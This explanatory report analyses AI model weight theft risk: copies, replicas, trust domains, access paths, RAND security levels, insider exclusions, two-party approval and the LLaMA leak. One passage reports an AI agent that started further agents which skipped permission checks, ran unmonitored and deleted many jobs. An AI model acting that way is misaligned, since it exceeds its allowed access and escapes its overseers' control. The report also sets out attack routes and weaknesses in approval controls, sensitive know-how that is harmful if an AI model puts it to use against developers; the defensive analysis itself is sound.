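# AI model theft risk: the number of developers compared with the number of weight copies and access paths

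## What can be counted: developers, copies, people and access paths

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A large model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with the full set can run the model without its developer. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, mostly keep their weights private and sell access instead. A customer sends a question over the internet, the model runs in a data centre, and the customer receives only the answer.

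The number of developers is one of several numbers that could matter for theft risk. Discussions of how to prevent theft often start with it, because each company is a target and fewer companies would seem to mean less risk. The same weights may also be stored on many machines in several buildings and be accessible to many people, and it is not obvious which of these numbers matters most.

### Why one copy is enough

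Training a large AI model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs chips and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

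*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a weight file gives its holder a working capability at once. A stolen research idea, such as a better training method, is useful only to a group with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though it may then benefit several generations of models.

A thief who has one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as storage allows, so stealing the same model twice gains nothing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how an attacker might move weights out over a network, assumes that a partial set is far less valuable than a full one. The complete set is therefore the unit worth counting.

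The owner of stolen weights cannot get them back in any useful sense. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same point about weights that developers publish, since websites can take the files down but anyone who has saved a copy keeps it. They expect stolen weights to pose similar risks with fewer restraints, because the holder could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests and would not face the legal and commercial pressures on a legitimate company.

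This kind of theft also leaves the developer's own copy in place, so the service keeps running and the loss comes to light only if someone notices the copying or the model turns up elsewhere. RAND says the size of the files helps the defender, because large files are easier to monitor than small ones. But it also reports that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

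Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND does count one leak, arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta and Mistral. An amateur who stole a frontier model would probably show it off or sell it, so the small number of known cases is some evidence that amateurs have not succeeded. It is much weaker evidence about states, which would have good reason to keep a theft secret.

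### The case for fewer developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, gives a fair account of the argument for concentration, although it ends up doubting the conclusion. It considers merging the Western companies trying to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) into one project. There would be fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. The single project would have more money for security than any of its predecessors, and it would probably work closely enough with the US government to use the best protection the government has. Forethought thinks that, all else being equal, security would be stronger.

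Each developer also has its own suppliers, software libraries and contractors, and someone has to check all of them. After a merger, one team checks one set. If several developers hold models of about the same quality, a thief can target the one with the weakest security, so good security at four companies does little to offset bad security at a fifth.

Forethought leaves open whether merging AI projects into one would make theft less likely. It notes that some targets, such as security systems, increase with the number of projects. Others, such as people and buildings, increase with total size, so a big enough single project could have more of them than several smaller ones combined. A single project might also attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, before its defences were ready. The government could also supply or require strong security at several companies without a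 merger.

The point about size is the weaker of these doubts as it stands. It depends on the merged project being much bigger than the companies it replaced combined, and if the total staff and machines stay the same, merging them should remove some duplication. The point about motivation is harder to dismiss, but nobody has measured it. Forethought presents the piece as a rough research note, and it is an argument about a hypothetical merger with no data on actual attacks.

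The simple case for fewer developers also rests on the assumption that each developer has only one place to guard. RAND considers five settings where a model needs protection: training, research, the company's internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself. A merger does not close any of them. Suppose two companies of equal size combine and go on serving the same customers. They need roughly as much computing equipment as before, and roughly as many loaded model copies in total. If they retire one of their two models, the remaining model will run on both companies' machines, within reach of both companies' staff, so its exposure may double even though the number of developers has halved.

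### Counting inside one developer

A hypothetical developer has one model, two data centres and ten administrators. Each data centre keeps one encrypted copy of the weights in storage and has four groups of chips that process users' requests.

A *copy* is any complete set of the weights, in storage or loaded on running machines. A *replica* is a copy loaded across a group of chips to answer requests. This developer has eight replicas and two stored files, which makes ten copies. The number of replicas rises and falls with customer demand.

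A *usable copy* is one that is unencrypted, or whose decryption key is available to a person or system that can access the copy. On ordinary machines the eight replicas are usable, because the chips process unencrypted weights and anyone with full control of the machine can read them. Whether the two stored files are usable depends on who can get the key. If the administrators who can read the files can also fetch the key, encryption protects against someone who steals a disk but does very little against the administrators. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes an attacker who has already broken into a machine that serves users and found unencrypted weights there.

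Special hardware can keep data encrypted even in memory and release the key only to software whose identity has been verified. This approach, called confidential computing, would make some of the eight replicas unusable to most attackers, though exactly how many it would stop is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that even the most advanced of these systems depend on dozens of components, and that a breach of any one can expose the weights. A skilled state agency may therefore be able to use a copy that no other attacker could.

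A *trust domain* is a set of machines under the same administrators, credentials and controls, so that one breach can expose all of them. For example, a developer might have ten administrators and two data centres. If all ten use one login system that gives access to both sites, the developer has one trust domain, however far apart the sites are. If five people run each site, with separate credentials and no shared management software, the developer has two.

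An *access path* is a sequence of steps by which a person or program could reach a usable copy of the weights and take it away. For example, a thief might trick an administrator into giving up a password, log in to the management system, open a session on a machine that holds a replica and send the weights out over the network. The thief might instead pay the administrator to carry out a disk, or exploit a flaw in the software that handles users' requests without involving an administrator. RAND lists 38 techniques that could form part of such a path, in nine categories that range from stolen passwords and software flaws to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-in. Different kinds of techniques can provide independent routes to the weights, and in RAND's view, spending more to defend against one kind does not make up for a gap in another.

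Access paths are the hardest of these to count. In the version with one login system, ten administrators can each reach ten copies, which makes a hundred pairs of person and copy. They represent far fewer than a hundred separate risks, because nearly all of them run through the same login system and perhaps the same network exit. Splitting the sites into two trust domains cuts the pairs to fifty, but each administrator can still reach five copies, and a thief needs only one. The split limits how much a single breach exposes, which helps when the two sites hold different models. If both hold the same model, the developer has two places to defend, and a thief can steal it from either one.

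For the same reason, the raw number of copies can mislead. A ninth replica in the same hall, on the same kind of machine and under the same people, gives a thief almost no new way in, while a third data centre with its own staff gives several. A single copy that an engineer left on a research server for a test and forgot may be the greatest risk. RAND lists exploiting extra, less secure copies as a separate attack technique, and uses it as its example of how a thief could get the weights from an organisation whose security is otherwise comprehensive. It also treats gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections.

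### Three different risks

"The risk of theft" can mean at least three things, and the number of developers affects each of them differently.

The chance that somebody steals a given model within, say, a year depends on its usable copies, the trust domains they sit in, the people with access, and how hard attackers try. Other developers matter only indirectly, for example because attackers divide their attention among developers.

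Another risk is that somebody steals *any* frontier model. The chance of this is at least as high as the chance for the most exposed model, and each additional developer raises it directly by adding another opportunity for theft. People who want fewer developers usually have this risk in mind. A merger lowers it unless the surviving model becomes so much easier or more tempting to steal that the gain disappears. How much the separate chances add up depends on what the developers have in common.

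Expected harm weighs each possible theft by the damage that would follow, so it depends heavily on who the thief is. Forethought argues that a single project would leave fewer actors able to carry out a theft, but would also give China, one of the most capable actors, a stronger motive. It concludes that centralising is more likely to limit the spread of dangerous technology in general than to stop China in particular.

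The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing. Bengio and colleagues describe the *marginal risk* of deliberately releasing a model as the amount by which the release raises the danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same measure can be applied to theft. In February 2026 they estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best ones free to download, so a thief who took a closed model would gain a lead of months. This is somewhat reassuring, but they also warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases.

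The chance of theft and the expected harm from theft can move in opposite directions. Suppose five developers with similar models merge, pool their chips and build one model that is years ahead of any other. The chance that somebody steals a frontier model might fall by half, but if a theft would do ten times the damage, expected harm would rise fivefold.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

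The likelihood of a theft depends as much on the attacker as on the target. RAND's 2024 report introduced the scale that developers and policymakers now use. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each.

| Attacker class | Rough upper size of one operation | Matching security level |
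|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1: can likely stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2: can likely stop most moderate or untargeted professional attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with real access and few resources | SL3: can likely stop criminal groups or insiders |
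| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state support | SL4: can likely stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The wording gets more cautious towards the bottom of the table because the higher levels are less certain. RAND built the scale from interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta's account of a Financial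 Times report, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 in December 2026.

Two details of the scale matter for counting. First, RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and it notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. The top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so a system that stops most of them may still be breached by one. Second, a level describes one system, though people tend to quote it for a whole company. If a developer protects its main data centre at SL4 but keeps another copy of the weights at SL2, a thief can target the SL2 copy.

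## Where one developer's weights are stored and run

A developer has to know where all the copies of its weights are before it can find the worst-protected one. Jason Clinton, who ran information security at Anthropic, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time on "protecting that one file", meaning the weights of the company's Claude models. He also said that new machines came online so often that what was true a month earlier had completely changed. A thief needs only one copy of the file, but the company has to guard many, because its engineers copy it at nearly every step between training and use.

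### How copies build up

A model with a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, would take up 2 terabytes. That size is plausible, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the company's weights as "multi-terabyte".

No single chip can hold that much, so the training software spreads the weights over a group of chips. A large cluster usually runs several such groups side by side on different batches of data and combines the results. Several complete copies of the weights can therefore exist at once, each changing every few seconds. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes a way to disguise weights in chip memory, treats training as the stage where developers have the tightest control, because the weights are short-lived and kept on a small number of closely managed clusters.

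Training also leaves more lasting copies. Machines fail during runs that take months, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot from which training can resume. A checkpoint is bigger than the finished model. With Adam, the standard method for adjusting weights, it typically holds each weight as a 32-bit number, plus two running averages of the same size. That comes to 12 bytes per weight, or 12 terabytes for the whole model. Keeping one checkpoint a day from a 90-day run takes about a petabyte. The early checkpoints hold a much worse model, but the last few are nearly as good as the run's final result, and they predate the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

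Reinforcement learning creates another kind of copy. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each group of machines running these attempts needs a complete and fairly recent copy of the weights, so during this phase a training cluster contains replicas much like those later used to serve customers.

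Once the model is finished, the developer stores a master file and backs it up. It may also make compressed versions, which use fewer bits per weight so that the model fits on fewer chips. At 4 bits per weight, the 2-terabyte model shrinks to half a terabyte and loses a little quality. The developer or its hosting partner then copies the chosen version to storage in each region (a cloud company's group of data centres in one part of the world). Servers there may keep another copy on their own disks so that they can restart quickly. Each group of chips then loads the weights into memory, where they stay unchanged while the service runs. Some of these copies exist before the public launch if the developer uses the model internally first, as Anthropic does with its frontier models.

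| Where a copy arises | Is it complete? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the training cluster | Yes, across a group of chips | Until the run ends, changing constantly |
| Checkpoints | Yes, though early ones hold a weaker model | Until someone deletes them |
| Master file and backups | Yes | Years |
| Compressed versions | Yes, at slightly lower quality | As long as the product that uses them |
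| Regional storage | Yes | As long as the model is on offer there |
| Caches on servers' disks | Often, though some hold only one server's share | Hours to months, or longer if nobody clears them |
| Replicas in chip memory | Yes, across a group of chips | Until the service restarts or moves |
| Versions customised for one client | Sometimes; others are small add-ons that need the original weights | As long as the client uses them |

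A thief who controls the software that loads a replica's weights can copy the whole model, while one who can read only a single chip's memory gets part of it. If the 2-terabyte model is split evenly across 64 chips, that part is one sixty-fourth, or about 31 gigabytes.

On the hardware that Jain and colleagues describe, confidential computing controls which software may read a chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting that memory would slow the model too much. They say most services do not use confidential computing at all, because it increases response times by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Their own product is meant to protect these unencrypted weights, so their estimate of how many services lack confidential computing deserves more caution than their description of the hardware.

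Checkpoints and caches are risky because no customer notices when they are in the wrong place. A replica that malfunctions interrupts the service, so somebody investigates, but a forgotten checkpoint disrupts nothing and can go unnoticed until a thief finds it.

### Anthropic's inventory

An appendix to the February edition of Anthropic's report groups the company's models by where they run. Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was available on four services: Anthropic's own, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. So were Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and the older commercial models. Claude Gov, a family of versions with fewer refusals for national-security work, ran on two further systems, AWS Secret Cloud and AWS Top Secret Cloud. All its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. Anthropic did not monitor how they used it.

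The appendix also covers models that customers never see by name. Some classify requests to prevent misuse, some produce training data, and some score other models' answers. Anthropic and its customers had also made customised versions, the most capable of them based on Haiku 4.5. These versions ran on Anthropic's own service and Bedrock. For some categories, Anthropic says only that they contain a large number of models.

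Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 fell under ASL-3, Anthropic's stronger set of safeguards, while Haiku 4.5 had only the baseline set. That seems reasonable, because a stolen Haiku 4.5 would do less damage, but it means that Anthropic's weights have quite different levels of security depending on the model.

Anthropic also stores the weights of old models. The report lists 19 Claude releases, going back to Claude 1. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. When it stops selling a model, it removes the replicas but keeps a stored copy.

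A surface is a place where customers can get access to a model, and it does not necessarily hold the weights. A cloud company can sell access and pass the requests on to machines elsewhere. Anthropic's own service counts as one surface, but it may span several companies' buildings because Anthropic rents much of its computing. The inventory does not give the number of replicas, regions or chips, but it is more than most developers have published, and it shows that one company's models reach customers through at least six separate environments.

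By mid-2026, counting product names was no longer a reliable way to count weight files. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (2026) describes them as two configurations of one new model. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the two have identical weights. Fable 5 was released to the public with broader use of classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 remained invitation-only. The research firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, refers to traffic for both on third-party platforms as well as Anthropic's own.

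The restriction on Mythos 5 limits who may use the model through the official service, but it does not reduce the number of copies of the weights that could be stolen. Every replica that serves Fable 5 to the public contains the same weights, and a thief who took them would have the model without the classifiers.

Some weight files don't correspond to any product. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of them, Model 2, appears alongside Mythos 5 in Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that edition, the blogger thezvi thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and quotes a passage describing it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. A model for internal use needs far fewer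 replicas than one with millions of customers. A developer's most valuable weights may therefore be among its least copied, and a count of all its copies would mostly reflect its popular products.

### OpenAI and Google

As of October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone except its partner Microsoft, VentureBeat reported.

OpenAI had named one outside host in 2023, and by the end of 2025 five companies had agreed to supply it with machines that could hold its weights. During 2025 it arranged computing capacity with Oracle, CoreWeave and Google Cloud, and that November it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon. A capacity contract does not show which models run where, and some of these machines may never hold a frontier model.

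In 2025 OpenAI also delivered the weights of one of its reasoning models to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, to run on a supercomputer there. This copy barely changes the total of thousands of replicas, but it adds a trust domain because it has its own administrators, building and security rules. It may well be one of OpenAI's best-protected copies, but a foreign intelligence agency would already have reasons to be interested in the laboratory.

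Google owns its main data centres and designs its own AI chips, so it can serve its Gemini models to most customers without handing the weights to another company. It may have as many copies as OpenAI, in as many regions, but Google sets the rules for all of its copies.

Google departs from that arrangement when a customer wants Gemini on its own premises. It announced this option in 2025, through Google Distributed Cloud, for banks, governments and others who cannot send their data elsewhere. The customer houses the machines, and some installations have no internet connection. This prevents a remote thief from simply sending the weights out over the network, but it also makes tampering harder for Google to notice. Each of these customers adds a site where the weights are stored, whereas an ordinary new customer at most slightly increases the number of replicas.

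### Estimating the number of replicas

None of the three companies publishes how many replicas it runs. A rough estimate needs only a division:

replicas ≈ chips that serve users ÷ chips per replica

The size of the weights sets a minimum for the number of chips each replica needs. Amazon's Trainium2 chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 21 chips (2,000 ÷ 96 ≈ 20.8), and a 4-terabyte model needs at least 42. The chips also need memory for the conversations in progress. Amazon links these chips in groups of 64, so 64 is a reasonable assumption for one replica of a very large model.

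Amazon said in October 2025 that Project Rainier, the computing cluster it built for Anthropic, contained nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. If all of them served a single model and each replica used 64 chips, there would be about 7,800 replicas.

That assumption is clearly false, because Anthropic also uses such chips for training, and the estimate changes a lot under different assumptions. Suppose 40 per cent of the chips serve users and half of those run the best model. That leaves 100,000 chips and about 1,600 replicas. If the developer then compresses the model to fit on 16 chips, the same chips hold 6,250 replicas. Compression can therefore increase the number of copies, as well as making each one smaller and easier to steal. The total could also be higher because Project Rainier is only part of Anthropic's computing capacity. In October 2025 the company announced a deal with Google for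 up to a million more chips, of a different design. This arithmetic supports only the rough conclusion that a leading developer probably has between a thousand and a few tens of thousands of replicas of its main model.

The total for one developer varies widely depending on what is counted. The table below uses the earlier figure of 7,800 replicas and the six environments from Anthropic's inventory. For illustration, it also assumes 90 training checkpoints and 30 regions that each store one full and one compressed version of the weights.

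| Unit | Total | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that hold part of the model | 500,000 | Amazon's rounded figure for Project Rainier |
| Replicas | 7,800 | 500,000 ÷ 64 |
| Stored files | 150 | 30 regions × 2 versions, plus 90 checkpoints |
| Regions | 30 | Assumption |
| Trust domains | 6, or as few as 1 | One per environment, unless they share credentials |
| Developers | 1 | |

If the answer is six, there are 1,300 replicas for every trust domain, and a count of developers misses five of the six.

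The number of trust domains is the hardest to pin down, because a copy can belong to two at once. Suppose the developer's engineers use one system to send each new version of the model to all six environments. An attacker who takes over that system can reach every copy, so for that attack all the copies are in a single trust domain. An attacker who breaks into one cloud company reaches only the copies on its machines, so for that attack those copies form a separate domain. A defender has to plan for both. How much access a cloud company's own staff have complicates the count further. *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether Anthropic counts them as insiders.

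### Growth through new providers

These totals also grow at different rates. If the developer doubles the number of chips in its existing halls, it has 15,600 replicas in the same 30 regions under the same administrators. If it instead rents 10,000 chips from a small company it has not used before, it adds about 156 replicas, or 2 per cent, along with a seventh trust domain and a new group of people to maintain the machines.

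According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more possible ways in. It also expects models to improve faster than defences. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models or copy their abilities through the official service, it expects stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison.

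One reason to take the statement seriously is that a developer has little to gain from admitting that its expansion makes theft easier. But the statement includes no figures and does not establish how much of the added exposure comes from new providers and how much from size alone. The word "uneven" suggests that new providers matter more. If every host were equally secure, another one would add some ways in but would not give a thief an easier target. If the six existing environments all meet RAND's SL3 and the new provider meets only SL2, a criminal gang that could not get the weights from any of the first 7,800 replicas can now get them from the 156 at the new provider.

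## Who can reach the weights, and how known leaks happened

A new hosting company adds maintenance staff as well as machines, and some of those staff may be able to reach the weights. People with access are harder to count than machines because "access" can mean very different things. If thousands of a developer's staff have access to its best model, most of them may only be able to ask it questions, which gives them about as much access to the weights as a paying customer has. A few dozen may be able to open the folder that holds the files, and they would need only two terabytes of storage to copy them.

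### Four kinds of access

Some people can read the weight files directly. Researchers who continue a model's training, compress it or study its internal workings usually need the weights, as do the engineers who load them onto new machines. People who only test the model's answers can use the ordinary query interface instead.

Some people can't read the weights but can give themselves permission to, so a list of who can read them today would leave these people out. An administrator who runs the company's login system may have no right to open the weights but could gain it within minutes, because that administrator also controls who may open them. The owner of the cloud account is in a similar position, as is anyone who can reset a colleague's login.

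The software on a replica loads the weights using a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program. An engineer who edits that software could steal the weights without having permission to read them, by adding a few lines that make the program read the weights and send them out in pieces. Companies normally require a colleague to review such changes.

This group includes people outside the company, because AI services use a lot of free software that outsiders maintain. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a compression tool installed on a huge number of servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer before adding the backdoor. The attack apparently targeted servers in general, but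 the same method would work on a library that loads model weights.

People who can only query a model are by far the largest group. They can't download the weights, but they can collect the model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

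Queries can reveal part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 by sending carefully chosen queries and doing algebra on the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make this harder. One layer is a tiny part of a large model, and nobody has publicly shown a way to get the rest through queries.

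No leading developer has published how many people can read its weights, grant themselves access or change the code that runs alongside the weights. Total staff numbers give only a loose upper limit. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so it did not have "thousands of staff" of its own then. Google's parent company had 183,323 employees at the end of 2024, the great majority of whom have nothing to do with Gemini.

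The one large published figure covers people who could only query the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, puts the number of outside workers on the company's human feedback platforms at roughly 50,000 between May 2025 and April 2026. These workers rate or write conversations that Anthropic uses in training. Outside vendors hired and vetted them, often poorly, and Anthropic concedes that a malicious person could probably have got such a job before April 2026. In February, the company had not considered these platforms a source of risk. Because its risk assessment missed a group this large, its private counts of the smaller groups may also have gaps.

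### Standing access, temporary access and stolen logins

Standing access is permission that lasts until someone removes it. Temporary access expires after a set period, and the person then has to request it again.

Suppose 200 engineers each need to work with the weights for two hours a month. If they all have standing access, a thief can use any one of their logins to reach the weights at any time in the month, which has roughly 730 hours. If each engineer has access only for the two hours of work, a login stolen at a random moment has a 0.3 per cent chance (2 ÷ 730) of giving access to the weights at that moment. At a typical moment, at most one of the 200 has live access.

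The change does much less to prevent theft by the engineers themselves. All 200 can still request access, and any of them who wants to steal the weights can wait until their work gives them a good reason to ask. A company that switches to temporary access may therefore report far fewer people with access, even though just as many employees could steal the weights.

Standing access also tends to remain after it is no longer needed. In 2023 the security firm Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had shared some open models through a public link that gave full control of a storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers, and the link was not due to expire until 2051.

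A typical login theft starts with a fake login page. The employee types in a password and a one-time code, and the thief's software passes both to the real site within seconds. The real site then sends the thief's software a session token, a string of characters that keeps a user logged in. Malware on the employee's laptop can also steal a token after a genuine login.

Anthropic described several controls against this in February 2026. The last column of the table below is this report's inference from how each control works, not Anthropic's assessment.

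| Control | What it is meant to stop | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security keys that work only on the genuine site | Fake login pages | Malware that takes the token after a real login |
| Approval of individual devices | Logging in from the thief's own computer | A thief who controls an approved laptop |
| A list of approved software | Malware on employees' devices | A flaw in a program on the list |
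| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | Using a token long after stealing it | A quick theft, or a thief who stays on the laptop and waits |
| Rules on network location | Using a stolen token from elsewhere | Commands sent from inside the approved network |

A remote thief has to get past several of these at once, so together they are much stronger than any one alone. An employee who decides to steal the weights already passes all five, having the right key, laptop, software and location.

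According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a push that began in early April moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company also cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It doesn't say how many accounts had this access before or after, so outsiders can't tell whether the cut was large.

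Automated accounts matter because a login can now do a lot without its owner. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them were monitored. Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to check. Someone who used the same gap to copy files would have had no reason to delete anything, so Anthropic might not have noticed.

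### Two-party authorisation

The usual answer to a dishonest employee, or a stolen login, is to require a second person's agreement. With *two-party authorisation*, nobody can get access to the weights alone. A typical request goes like this:

1. An engineer asks for access to a particular model's weights and gives a reason and a length of time.
2. The access software checks that the engineer's job allows such requests and that the engineer has logged in properly.
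3. A second employee reads the request and approves or refuses it.
4. After approval, the software issues a temporary credential for that engineer and that model, and records both names.
5. The credential expires, and the engineer has to ask again.

Anthropic requires a second employee's approval for access to weights. OpenAI described a similar system in 2024, in which several people must approve access to sensitive resources and that access expires. Requiring a second approval makes bribery considerably harder, because a thief has to recruit two people, or one who can fool the other. A single stolen login is also no longer enough to reach the weights.

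Approval by a second person works only if that person reads the request. Most approvers will never see a malicious request, and people who approve hundreds of honest ones stop looking closely. Anthropic found this with its own staff, who confirm the commands that a coding agent wants to run. The company judged this check weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious and so become careless. People may take more care over requests for weights, which are rarer and more serious, but they will almost never find a malicious one there either.

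Even a careful approver usually agrees to a session without being able to see what happens in it. An engineer might log in for a good reason, such as "Investigate slow responses on this replica", and may do that work but also copy the weights. A stricter version requires the approver to approve the exact command or program. This is safer but much slower, and the approver has to understand the code.

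Shared administrator accounts also weaken the rule. If five administrators use one account called "admin", no one can tell from the log which of them made a request. One of the five could also make a request from a personal account and approve it as "admin", and the software would record two accounts for one person.

A thief can get the same result by controlling a colleague's account. According to a 2014 memo from the US National Security Agency, Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked there as a system administrator, asked a colleague to type a password at Snowden's computer, captured it and used it to reach more classified material. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues out of their passwords. After the leaks in 2013, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators and a plan to cut their number by about 90 per cent. The cut supports the two-person rule, because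 approvers can pay more attention when there are fewer requests.

The administrators of the approval software are the hardest to constrain, because they can get around a two-person approval rule without a partner. They can add an account, reset a colleague's security key or switch the rule off. Other engineers would have to conspire in pairs, and a team of ten has 45 possible pairs. Companies also tend to keep an emergency route so that an engineer can fix an outage when nobody is available to approve the access. The usual safeguard is an alarm and a later review, which may come after the weights have been taken.

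Programs need an exception too. Replicas restart too often for two people to approve each loading of the weights, so service accounts have standing permission. For those accounts, the second person's check has to happen earlier, when a colleague reviews the code. The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic merges into its production systems, and Anthropic uses both automated and human review. Automated review may catch more mistakes than tired people do, but it also makes the reviewing software worth attacking.

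Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works at a particular company. In February, Anthropic withheld, for public safety reasons, part of its description of two-party approval. In August, it listed ten controls but, according to ai.rud.is, withheld caveats about six of them without saying which six.

### The insiders Anthropic excludes

Anthropic says its protections may not stop some of its own staff. Its ASL-3 safeguards, which cover its more capable models, are meant to stop criminal groups, activists, corporate spies and "unsophisticated" insiders, but not "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic uses this term for any insider who has standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access to them.

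The name is misleading, because the definition depends on access rather than skill. A new engineer who may request an hour on a replica counts as sophisticated. People who can read the weights clearly fall under the exclusion, as would all 200 engineers in the earlier example, whether their access is standing or temporary. People who only write code that later runs on a replica fall under it only if that counts as access to the system. Critics also dispute whether the term covers staff at the cloud companies that host Claude.

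Anthropic's wording varies. Elsewhere in the February report, it excludes "sophisticated insiders" and insiders with persistent access as if they were separate groups, and does not mention people who can request access. This narrower exclusion would leave many more employees within the scope of the protections.

Anthropic added the exclusion to its policy on 14 May 2025, about a week before it published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and released Claude Opus 4 under the new safeguards. The company presented the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed. He argued that if "systems that process model weights" covers everything except a tightly restricted query interface, the exclusion could cover a high fraction of Anthropic's employees. Nobody outside the company can settle this without a count of the employees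 covered, which Anthropic could publish.

The excluded employees still need a second person's approval, and the company still logs and monitors what they do, but Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a determined employee. This standard is weaker than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name, because SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with real access and few resources. It is also weaker than what Anthropic recommends for the industry as a whole, which thezvi summarises as making weights secure enough that theft adds no significant risk of catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

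Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, since few other developers have described their limits so precisely. Someone has to operate the machines, and a promise to stop every operator would probably be false. But the people Anthropic doesn't promise to stop have the most direct access to the weights, so its protections are weakest against those most able to steal them.

### Weights that got out

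The best-known leak of weights, that of Meta's LLaMA language models, involved no break-in. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights under a non-commercial licence to researchers who applied through a form. Approved applicants received a way to download the files. About a week later, somebody posted the whole set on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a format that lets users download files from one another. Another user then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own public code page.

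The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a home hard drive. Meta has never publicly identified the leaker, who was presumably someone with approved access or someone who got the files from such a person. By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for the model. Most came after the leak, but the figure gives an idea of how many people a single developer can end up trusting. Meta gave approved users complete copies to keep on their own machines, so two-party authorisation and hourly logins could not have prevented the leak.

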